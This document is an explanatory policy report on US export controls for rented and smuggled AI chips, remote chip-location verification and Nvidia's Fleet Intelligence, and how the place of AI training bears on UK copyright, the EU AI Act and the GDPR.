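The most disputed part of the rule is BIS's claim that the 2023 headquarters test was never limited to companies that received the chips. BIS says a chip was also "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the data center's total computing power. Holland & Knight notes that BIS advises companies that violated this requirement to report themselves.

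The old and new tests can give different results. Suppose an operator in Malaysia bought 2,000 H100s in 2024. If it planned to rent 1,100 of them, or 55% of the computing power, to a Beijing company, the original shipment needed a license on BIS's interpretation. If it planned to rent 900, or 45%, the shipment did not need one on that ground. A company with 40% of a very large data center could have far more chips than in either case and still not be its primary user. The new limit depends on the amount of computing power rather than the customer's share, and both the 900-chip and 1,100-chip rentals exceed it.

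Nvidia had reportedly told data centers not to rent more than 49% of their capacity to Chinese companies. This cap would have kept them just below BIS's majority test, which suggests that at least one supplier knew about the risk before the rule appeared. The cap gives no protection under the new limit.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier rentals "contestable", and WilmerHale gives several reasons to doubt them. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. Operators could reasonably have taken both as signs that renting was legal.

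BIS can reply that "for" has a wider meaning than "to", and that a data center built mainly to serve one company is for that company in an ordinary sense. Its interpretation also concerns the purpose of a shipment, whereas its earlier advice concerned the service provided afterwards. That distinction is plausible when an operator fills a data center with chips to fulfill a contract with a Chinese developer, but less convincing when an operator buys chips for general use and later finds that one customer is using most of them. If BIS penalized the second operator for the original purchase, a court would have to decide whether that operator had fair warning.

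BIS has long restricted exports according to the buyer's intended use, so the new rule's license requirement for exporting more chips to a data center with Chinese customers seems to have a fairly secure legal basis. Requiring a license for chips that arrived years ago is harder to defend, because nothing crosses a border and the operator may only be continuing a service. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule without a new statute.

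### Burden, enforcement and Chinese chips

The rule creates work even for companies that have no Chinese customers. A supplier selling servers to a German university may need to learn how the university checks who uses them, and a cloud company may have to ask its customers who owns them and what they do with the results. Large operators already have compliance departments, but a small one might refuse foreign customers to avoid these checks. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises investors who finance data centers to review their exposure as well.

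BIS expects only about a hundred more license applications a year, according to ChinaTalk. That looks manageable, but it leaves out the cost of checking all the customers who turn out not to need a license. Supporters can answer that without these checks, a Chinese company could rent through an intermediary and the limit would have little effect. A higher limit would exempt more small operators, but would also make it easier to assemble a lot of computing power from several suppliers.

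Another objection is that the rule will help Chinese chipmakers. Moonshot plans to approach them about training on their processors, and Zhipu and DeepSeek already work with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend chips. A developer that adapts its software to Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia if the rules change. Each new customer would give Huawei income and experience, and the United States would lose some of its influence over Chinese AI.

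But the Chinese government was already promoting domestic chips and blocking the H200, so the new rule is not the only reason for developers to switch to them. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Chinese chipmakers still struggle to supply enough computing power for training. He considers 2027 critical for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule could add about six months to the American lead if the US government enforces it. The gain would probably be temporary if Chinese chip production grew quickly, and much more valuable if manufacturing problems persisted.

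The rule also fits awkwardly with the H200 policy. The United States will consider allowing the sale of H200s to a company in Shanghai, which would keep them permanently, but it requires a license before a data center in Malaysia can rent the same company 758 of them. Washington has more control over rented chips than sold ones, because an operator can disconnect a customer, so an American official worried about Chinese capabilities might prefer rentals. The policy on Blackwell chips is closer to that preference, since they exceed the limits for case-by-case sales to China but can still be rented if BIS grants a license.

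The rule's effect will depend largely on how BIS uses that discretion. Refusing most applications would make the rule almost a ban, but approving most of them with conditions, such as limits on the number of chips or reports on their use, could let Chinese developers keep renting under American supervision. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. Enforcement also depends on information from foreign operators, many of whom earn money from the customers they are supposed to report.

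## Checking where a chip is

BIS can approve a shipment of AI chips to a data center in Malaysia, but it has few ways to find out whether the chips stay there. One export-control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia in 2025, according to *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, an article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Inspections of how foreign buyers use American goods have historically covered less than 1% of them. Some lawmakers and researchers therefore favor checking locations remotely, using features that the newest chips already have.

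### Estimates of smuggling, and one prosecution

Smugglers often start with a legal purchase. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment can be a handful of GPUs or as many as 10,000.

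Estimates of the total are rough, and they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it covers | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140,000 GPUs in 2024 | Advanced chips smuggled into China | Cited by the Atlantic Council | No range or method given |
| $1 billion in three months | Nvidia chips that reached China through Southeast Asian ports | A Financial Times investigation, cited by Transformer | Covers a short period and counts money, not chips |
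| Over 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026 | Sales driven by China, through illegal diversion and Southeast Asian intermediaries | Culper Research, cited in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee | Culper is a short-seller, so it profits if Nvidia's shares fall |

The first two figures are compatible. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, $1 billion would buy about 33,000 chips, and smuggling at that pace would bring in about 133,000 a year. The Culper figure is much broader because sales to an intermediary can include chips that stay in Southeast Asia and are used remotely by Chinese companies.

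Even the lower numbers would matter for training. If 140,000 chips each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second and worked as one cluster, they would need just over eight days to finish the training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier. But smuggled chips probably end up with many owners, which makes them less useful for a single large run.

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the defendants allegedly fooled inspectors by sending the real servers to China and setting out non-working replicas with manufacturer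 labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. These accusations come from an indictment and are not court findings.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted. In June 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), he argued instead that an advanced data center built from smuggled products cannot work without trusted software, networking and continuing support. That may be true of the newest systems, which fill whole racks. It is less convincing for ordinary eight-chip servers, and a US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model.

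### Measuring distance by signal delay

The leading proposal for remote checks relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A chip that answers a message very quickly must be close to the sender. The check has five steps:

1. **Identity.** As in confidential computing, each chip signs messages with its own built-in secret key. The verifier can check the signature without knowing the key.
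2. **Challenge.** A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. **Reply.** The chip signs the number and sends it back. Since nobody could predict the number, the owner cannot have prepared the answer in advance.
4. **Timing.** The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
5. **Distance.** The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be. Other landmarks repeat the check, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all their circles overlap.

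The formula for the last step is

d ≤ s × (t − p) / 2

Here d is the distance in kilometers, s is the signal's speed in kilometers per millisecond, t is the total time in milliseconds, and p is the shortest time the chip could take to sign. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. If the verifier doesn't know p, it can safely use zero, which only makes the circle larger.

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fiber. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid reply from a chip after 6 ms. The chip is within 300 × 6 / 2 = 900 km, or within 600 km if the signal went through fiber all the way. If signing takes at least 1 ms, the limits fall to 750 km and 500 km. The vacuum-speed limit is safer because it holds whatever connection the owner has.

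The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur. A reply from there would take at least 12 ms even at the speed of light in a vacuum, so a 6 ms reply rules out China. The chip could be in Malaysia, but Singapore and parts of Indonesia and Thailand are also close enough to reply in that time. More landmarks would help, but they could hardly distinguish a data center in Singapore from one just across the strait in Johor. This is a serious problem for a customer who needs processing to stay in one country, though it matters less to a government worried about China.

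A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, because congestion, an indirect route or the chip's owner can delay a reply from a nearby chip. BIS would therefore have to require a sufficiently fast reply and investigate when none came, instead of waiting for proof that a chip was in China.

### What the tests found and what the system would cost

Real networks are slower than the formula's ideal, so accuracy depends on having a landmark nearby. Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested this on rented GPUs in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. In one test, they measured the delay from a machine supposedly in Sofia to 30 servers with known positions. The tightest circle they could draw around the machine's possible locations had a radius of 3,168 km. It ruled out nine cities, including New York and Singapore, but not Reykjavik.

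RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world, gave much better results. For an Nvidia B200, 169 devices replied. One gave a physically impossible result, probably because its registered location was wrong, and was discarded. The other 168 placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device had a round trip of 0.79 ms, which alone put the chip within 79 km of that device. An older V100 had fewer devices nearby, and the method placed it within 270 km of its declared site.

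Alpay and Alpay designed their check for people who rent GPUs, and it needs no help from the chip's maker. A hospital that rented a GPU in Frankfurt and ran its own software there could use such a check to test the operator's promise about the GPU's location. A Copilot customer could not, because it sends requests to a finished service and cannot run a test program on Microsoft's chips. In both cases, if the chip were near a border, it might remain uncertain which country it was in.

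The cost of a worldwide system seems modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne, which estimates that developing the chips' built-in software would cost less than $1 million and a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Over five years, both would cost at most about $63.5 million. If the network checked a million chips, it would cost at most $12.50 per chip a year, a tiny fraction of a chip's price.

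These amounts cover only the measuring system. BIS would also need staff to keep a register of chips and their approved locations, and to investigate chips that don't respond. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would fully close the gap in its resources.

Researchers have built a simple prototype of location-checking technology for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a version that measures communication delays to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's version is due to appear first on Blackwell chips.

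### Fingerprints that could replace the key

Delay measurements are reliable only if the proof of the chip's identity is reliable too. If an owner could extract a chip's secret key, another device could use it to answer in the chip's place while the real chip was somewhere else. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each chip by tiny differences that arise during manufacturing.

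The test program runs on a GPU's processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, of which an H200 has 132. They race repeatedly to increase a shared counter by one, and each records the number it finds there. The order in which they reach the counter varies slightly from chip to chip, so the list of numbers works as a fingerprint. The verifier also sends a seed, a number that changes which threads take part and how long each waits. Every seed produces a different fingerprint, so the chip's owner cannot reuse an earlier answer.

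Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each with two seeds, for 480 runs. For each chip and seed, they stored eight fingerprints as a reference and treated the other two as new readings. They then looked for the stored fingerprint closest to each new one, measuring distance as

D = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

where a and b are the two lists of numbers.

| Method | Correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
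|---|---|---|
| One new reading | 98.8% | 97.3%–99.5% |
| The better match of two readings | 100% | 98.5%–100% |

These are good results for a first test, but 24 chips is a very small number. Among 100,000 chips, similar fingerprints would be much more likely, and an error rate of 1.2% would produce about 1,200 mistakes each time someone checked every chip. Tee and Happel expect a larger system to need more readings per chip, and they have not yet shown that fingerprints survive transport, restarts, aging and changes in temperature. Alpay and Alpay found some evidence of stability with a different fingerprint, based on memory delays, which barely changed during six hours of heavy work on one GPU.

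Timing is a harder problem. One run of the program takes about 2.9 seconds, while a signal crosses a region in milliseconds. If the owner could make the program run 1% faster, that would save 29 ms, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km farther through fiber in each direction. The fingerprint would still identify the chip, but the delay would no longer show that it was close. For the delay to be reliable evidence of location, the program's running time would have to be very consistent and very hard to shorten.

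Registration would also take time. The verifier can use each seed only once, so weekly checks for five years would need about 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, the manufacturer would have to run the program for about 100 minutes on every chip before selling it. That is feasible for new chips, but chips already in use would have to be registered separately under trusted conditions.

### Inspections, sales records and Fleet Intelligence

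Governments can also use older methods. Avellar and Grunewald compare several that could be ready in about a year, rating them by judgment rather than by testing.

| Method | What it can confirm | Main weakness | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping records | Who bought the chips and where the documented shipments went | People can forge documents, and foreign resellers are hard to trace | Low |
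| On-site inspection | Which chips are in the building that day | It is slow and expensive, and the owner may stage it | High |
| Live video tour | The same, without travel | The owner may use AI-generated video | Medium |
| Random return request | That the owner can deliver a particular chip to a US office within a day or two | It needs a full register and trained staff | High |
| Signal delay | That a working chip is within a certain distance | It covers only chips that are running and connected | High |

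The methods work better together. An inspector needs sales records to know which chips should be at a site, and a missing reply to a delay check can show which building to visit. In the Super Micro case, inspectors who only read serial numbers could have accepted the replicas, because a serial number can be copied onto a sticker. Asking the machines to sign a random number would have exposed the replicas, because signing requires a secret key that a sticker can't copy.

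Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and an inspector asks to see n chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one gap is about

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips in a large data center are missing, an inspector who checks a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% are missing, the chance is 45%, and the inspector would need to check about 300 chips to reach 95%. These figures hold only if the inspector chooses from a complete list and the owner cannot pass off other chips as the missing ones.

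Random return requests use the same principle without sending an inspector. The owner might have 24 to 48 hours to ship a chosen chip to a US embassy, which would make it difficult to retrieve a chip that had been moved to another country. Data centers already replace faulty chips, so a few more removals should not cause much disruption. A study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing center found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year.

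Nvidia has responded to smuggling with Fleet Intelligence, a service that automates part of the record-keeping. Owners install a small program on their servers that sends data about the GPUs to a cloud service Nvidia manages. They can use the service to see their inventory, find faults and check that nobody has altered the system. Nvidia publishes the program's code so that customers can examine it. The service was optional when Nvidia described it in December 2025.

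On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company gave no timetable and did not explain how audits would establish location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

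The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each were as powerful as three H100s, 100,000 of them would make up only 1.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought worldwide by the end of 2025. The cryptographic identity check works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the H100 and H200. The new requirement does not cover universities, banks or distributors, and a shell company can avoid it by not describing itself as a cloud provider.

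Smugglers have no reason to install Fleet Intelligence, so it will mainly help honest operators prove that they still have their chips. To find smuggled chips, Nvidia or BIS would have to compare the chips that report with a list of all chips sold, then investigate the missing ones.

Sellers in Southeast Asia have mixed feelings about the new checks. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with its regional hub in Malaysia, said US rules risked "vilifying an entire region" and slowed sales to customers who had already passed screening. He would still adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval.

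### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Members of both US parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks by law. The original text would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before they are exported, using methods that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect (quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*). Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

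The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia has decided to require Fleet Intelligence, so it is hard to argue that no form of tracking is feasible.

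The two positions may be partly about different methods. Newsroom America reports that the bill would accept facility inspections, formal company statements about where the chips are, or signals from the chips. Inspections and company statements already exist, but there is no worldwide network for measuring delays.

On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final version of the annual defense bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to unnamed people cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act had not become law by December 5, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. If it takes effect at the end of December with its original deadline, the Commerce Department will have until late June 2027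 to issue the requirement.

The requirement's effect would depend on what the department accepted. Eastland describes it as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". If regular inventory reports are enough, exporters may rely on documents, which Avellar and Grunewald consider the weakest evidence. The original text also applied to chips only when someone exported them, reexported them or transferred them within a foreign country, so an owner who kept its existing chips would not have to add anything to them.

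### Chips in storage, tampering and hidden customers

A chip can answer a challenge only while it is running and connected, which it is not in a warehouse or on a ship. Transformer reports that smugglers typically divert chips in transit, so measuring signal delay would not detect the diversion itself. BIS could set a deadline for each chip's first reply from its approved data center, but a chip that missed the deadline might already be in China. The United States could then investigate the seller and refuse to supply the buyer again, but it would have little chance of recovering the chip.

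A chip could also fail to reply for innocent reasons. It might be an unused spare, its building might have lost power, or it might be on a sensitive network with no internet connection. Its owner would then need another way to prove where it was, such as an inspection.

An owner with physical access has time and privacy to tamper with a chip, its server or its network connection. Confidential computing is also vulnerable to physical tampering. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing the chip and a small supervising processor in an enclosure that would erase the secret keys inside if anyone tried to open it. They consider some version technically feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Simpler checks can still be useful, because having to defeat them on thousands of chips raises a smuggler's costs and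 risk of discovery.

A chip's location also doesn't show who the customer is. In the earlier example, an American company operates chips in Malaysia and rents some of them to a Chinese developer. All of the chips could pass every location check before, during and after the rental. The Atlantic Council, which supports the Chip Security Act, accepts that location alone cannot establish how someone uses a chip. It recommends also looking at a data center's owners, managers and controls on cloud access. Enforcing the remote-access rule depends on the same kind of information. If smuggling became harder, more Chinese companies might try to rent chips through intermediaries instead.

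### Security, privacy and sovereignty

China publicly raised the security objection before the United States had required any tracking. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that the company also opposed adding "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, because hackers could exploit them.

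Supporters of location checks can reply that measuring a delay does not require a kill switch. The chip only has to sign a number and send it back, and a function separate from the rest of the chip can do this. Fleet Intelligence is also less intrusive than a backdoor in one respect, since its program only reads data and anyone can inspect the code. A company can require location reports and still oppose remote shutdown, so Nvidia's position is more consistent than it may appear.

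Some risks remain. New software can have flaws, and the landmark servers would be targets for attack. Customers may also worry that limited tracking will lead to stronger controls. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department study further safeguards, and Petrie and colleagues describe chips that could stop working if they failed to prove they were near an approved landmark. Buyers who plan to use their equipment for years have reason to ask whether a later update could add this function.

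How much a location check reveals about a chip's owner depends on the method. A delay check shows that a particular chip is running in a certain area, but not what data it is processing. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how heavily the owner uses its GPUs and their memory. A competitor could use that information to estimate when a company was training a large model. Nvidia's open code lets customers see what data leaves their servers, but not how Nvidia or the US government uses it afterwards. A system designed only to verify location could collect much less.

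For a country such as Malaysia, the main issue is who receives the reports. A Malaysian company may own the chips and serve only Malaysian customers, yet it would have to prove their location to an American manufacturer for audits by an American agency. The United States can reply that the buyer accepted this condition and that the alternatives are worse, such as sending US inspectors more often or refusing to export the chips. The Atlantic Council presents tracking as a basis for "trusted trade", in which partners get easier access to chips if they can show where their chips are.

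That argument is stronger if reliable reports lead to faster licenses. The November rule requires licenses for shipments to Malaysia whether or not the buyer uses Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia has not promised an exemption to buyers who install it. Without such a benefit, buyers would accept another American condition for little gain, and Huawei could advertise that its own chips have no American tracking. Even if the system worked exactly as Nvidia described, China would have reason to distrust tracked chips, because the system is meant to help the United States keep advanced chips out of China.

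## Getty Images v Stability AI, the EU AI Act and the place of training

A court hearing a copyright case may need to know where the chips were when a developer trained its model several years earlier, while export officials want to know where chips are now. Copyright is territorial, so UK law covers only copying in the UK. The photo agency Getty Images had to drop the largest part of its case against the English company Stability AI because it could not show that any training had taken place there. The duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, apply when a company puts a model on the EU market, wherever the chips used to train it were located.

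### Why Getty dropped its claim about training

Stability's Stable Diffusion models turn written prompts into images. Getty sued in January 2023, alleging that Stability had trained the first version on 7.3 million of Getty's works, according to *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims*, an account by Stability's lawyers, Bird & Bird. Stability accepted that at least some images had come from Getty's websites but denied that anyone had copied them in the UK.

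Training a model involves making copies. The High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) describes how Stability downloaded training images to Amazon's storage service and then made temporary copies in the memory of the GPUs. UK copyright law can cover temporary copies too, so it mattered where the chips were as well as where the files were stored.

The training was connected with several countries. Stability was incorporated in England, and researchers from a Munich university trained the first version over the internet, using a cluster outside the UK that Amazon, an American operator, had made available to Stability. For this claim, only the place of copying counted, so Stability's incorporation in England did not make up for the lack of copying in the UK.

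Getty had asked the court to infer that some copying took place in the UK, since Stability was a UK company with developers there. The judge, Joanna Smith, let that argument go to trial. Seven weeks before the trial, Getty tried to add a 28-page statement about where the work had happened, but Smith considered the amendment very late and thought allowing all of it would be unfair to Stability. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* also blames Stability's limited record-keeping and Getty's failure to follow up new lines of inquiry properly. Stability's witnesses then gave fairly convincing evidence that all training had run on foreign cloud servers, and that nobody had needed to download the data to computers in the UK. Getty abandoned the claim in June 2025, before closing arguments.

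The court therefore never decided whether training on copyrighted works without a license infringes UK copyright. It also made no finding about where the training took place, because Stability had not asked for one. When Smith dismissed the abandoned claims in December 2025, she had the order record how they had ended, so that nobody could later suggest that the court had ruled on them (the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025)). A claimant who can prove that a developer copied training data onto a server in Manchester could still win, but the developer will hold most of the evidence.

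### Importing the finished model

Getty kept a second copyright claim, about the finished model. UK law forbids a business to import an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". The term includes an imported article if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights were such an article because training them had involved copying its photographs.

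Smith accepted that an article can be an electronic file but held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. In an earlier case, a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of Getty's photographs, and Getty did not argue otherwise. One expert compared about 220 terabytes of training images with a 3.44-gigabyte weights file, which is roughly 64,000 times smaller.

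Another claimant might have a better case on different facts. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can sometimes produce an image nearly identical to one in its training data. A week after Smith's judgment, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics and that this amounted to copying.

Smith also decided what would follow if her reading of the law was wrong. Downloading the weights to a computer in the UK would count as importing them, and there may have been millions of such downloads. Using the model through Stability's DreamStudio website would not count, because the model stayed on servers abroad.

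Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the import claim, saying that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026, and The Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still referred to the appeal as current on November 23. The appeal will not revive the training claim, but if Getty wins, courts will have to judge a model downloaded in the UK as if it had been trained there. Moving the chips abroad will then no longer be enough to avoid UK copyright claims, though a developer could still keep the model on foreign servers and sell access to it.

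### The AI Act's market test

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, as large language models do. The Act's recitals (introductory notes) mention online access as well as downloads, so the Act can cover a hosted service that the UK import rule would not cover. A company that trained a model in France but sold it only in the United States would not have the Act's duties for providers, although French copyright law would apply to the copying.

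Providers must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. EU law generally allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for data mining, unless the owner has opted out. The policy must explain how the provider will find and respect these opt-outs. Recital 106 extends this duty to every provider on the EU market "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training took place. Its stated purpose is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by following lower standards elsewhere.

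Lawyers disagree about how much force the recital has. The Court of Justice has long held that a recital is not binding on its own, and the binding text, Article 53, does not mention training abroad. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which does not normally govern copying in Texas. On a narrow reading, a provider that trained there would have nothing to comply with. Supporters of a broader reading reply that Article 53 specifically requires respect for copyright owners' refusals, and that it would add little if it applied only to copying already covered by EU law. They also see the requirement as a condition for selling a product in the EU, much as a car built in Japan must meet EU emissions rules. The broader reading fits the Act's purpose better, but a provider fined for copying that was legal where it happened would have a serious argument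 in court.

The Act's computing threshold raises less doubt. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model does not pose the risks the Act addresses. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the provider must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

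The calculation includes computing done in any country. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations in Virginia and the same number in Malaysia, the total of 1.8 × 10²⁵ exceeds the threshold even though neither site does alone. The AI Act's threshold is based on the number of operations performed, whereas the US limit on remote access is based on the speed of the chips available to a customer. A cluster of 757 H100s, just within the US limit, would pass the European threshold in about five months at the speed assumed in earlier examples.

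A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it offers a general-purpose model there. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those that pose systemic risk. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the Commission's questions. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order the provider to withdraw it. A foreign company with no European assets might ignore a fine, as DeepSeek could have done, but would find it harder to keep European business customers after such an order. A withdrawal order would work poorly for open weights that people had already downloaded.

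### An invented model sold in London and Paris

Suppose an American company trains a model on chips in Virginia, using 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The training data include photographs by a British and a French photographer, who have both marked their websites as closed to data mining. The company sells the model in London and Paris, both as a download and as an online service. The weights contain no copies of the photographs.

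| Question | London, under UK copyright law | Paris, under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does the copying in Virginia create a duty? | No, because it took place outside the UK | The provider needs a copyright policy, but lawyers dispute whether the policy must cover this copying |
| Does selling downloads change anything? | They count as imports, but not of an infringing copy unless Getty wins its appeal | Yes, the model is on the EU market |
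| Does selling online access change anything? | No, because nothing enters the UK | Yes, in the same way |
| Does the amount of computing matter? | No | Yes, it exceeds the threshold |
| Who can act? | The photographer, in court | The Commission |

If the company had trained the model near London instead, the British photographer could sue over the copying itself. The UK's exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research, so it would not protect the company. The company's duties under the AI Act would stay the same, but it owes them to a regulator, and the Act gives the French photographer no right to damages. Because the copying took place in Virginia, both photographers would have to go to an American court to seek money for it.

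### European personal data and Article 3 of the GDPR

The location of the chips does not decide whether the GDPR applies, which makes it more like the AI Act than like UK copyright law. Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR covers the training itself, and it can apply even if nobody sells the model.

Article 3(1) of the GDPR covers organizations established in the EU, so a French company that trains on its customers' messages using chips in Texas must follow the GDPR at every step, and the transfer rules may also apply. The law is less clear for an American company with a French sales office. In 2014 the Court of Justice held, under the law that preceded the GDPR, that Google's American search engine was covered because its Spanish subsidiary sold the advertising that paid for it. By analogy, training could be covered if a European office sells the resulting model, but an office's work is not automatically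 linked that closely to training.

Article 3(2) of the GDPR applies to companies with no establishment in the EU when their data processing is related to serving or monitoring people there. Suppose an American developer trains a chatbot on posts from European web forums and sells it in Paris. The developer clearly offers a service to its Parisian users, so their chats are covered. Many of the people who wrote the forum posts will never use the chatbot, and the developer could argue that it offered them nothing. A regulator could answer that the training was related to the service because it made the service possible.

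Monitoring people is another possible basis for applying the GDPR. The French data-protection authority relied on it in 2022 when it fined Clearview AI, an American company that had built a face-recognition database from photographs on the web, €20 million. Ordinary training is harder to describe as monitoring, because a language model's developer usually wants general patterns, whereas Clearview's product identifies particular people. A developer that sold its chatbot only to Americans might therefore be outside the GDPR, even if it had trained on Europeans' data.

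Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, an American company does not come under the GDPR merely by hiring a processor in the EU. Renting chips in Frankfurt from a German operator would therefore not be enough to make the company subject to the GDPR, though the operator would have a processor's duties, such as keeping the data secure.

### Will developers move training to lenient countries?

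According to the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026), the Getty case shows that AI companies can train abroad, beyond the reach of UK copyright law. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that the UK's narrow data-mining exception gives copyright owners stronger protection on paper but is also why they cannot sue there. A broader exception might bring training to the UK and make lawsuits possible.

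The Getty case does not show that copyright law made Stability train abroad, though the argument is plausible. Any company that needs a large cluster has good reason to consider the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. Japan and Singapore adopted broad copyright exceptions for data analysis in 2019 and 2021. If lenient copyright law were enough to attract training, both should have become major centers, yet all countries outside the United States and China together have only about a tenth of GPU performance. This is a rough test, since power, land and export rules also affect where companies build, but it suggests that copyright law matters less than the supply of chips.

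Chinese developers have rented chips in Southeast Asia, which is better evidence that training can move abroad. But they did so to get chips they could not get at home, and a developer that already has a good cluster has much less reason to move.

The United States may also be less lenient than the argument assumes. The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) reports that an American appeals court rejected ROSS Intelligence's defense of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. ROSS had trained a legal search tool on material derived from a competitor's content. The court did not rule on generative AI, and two trial judges had found in 2025 that training on books was fair use, though one did not extend this to a library of pirated copies. Getty is also suing Stability in the United States.

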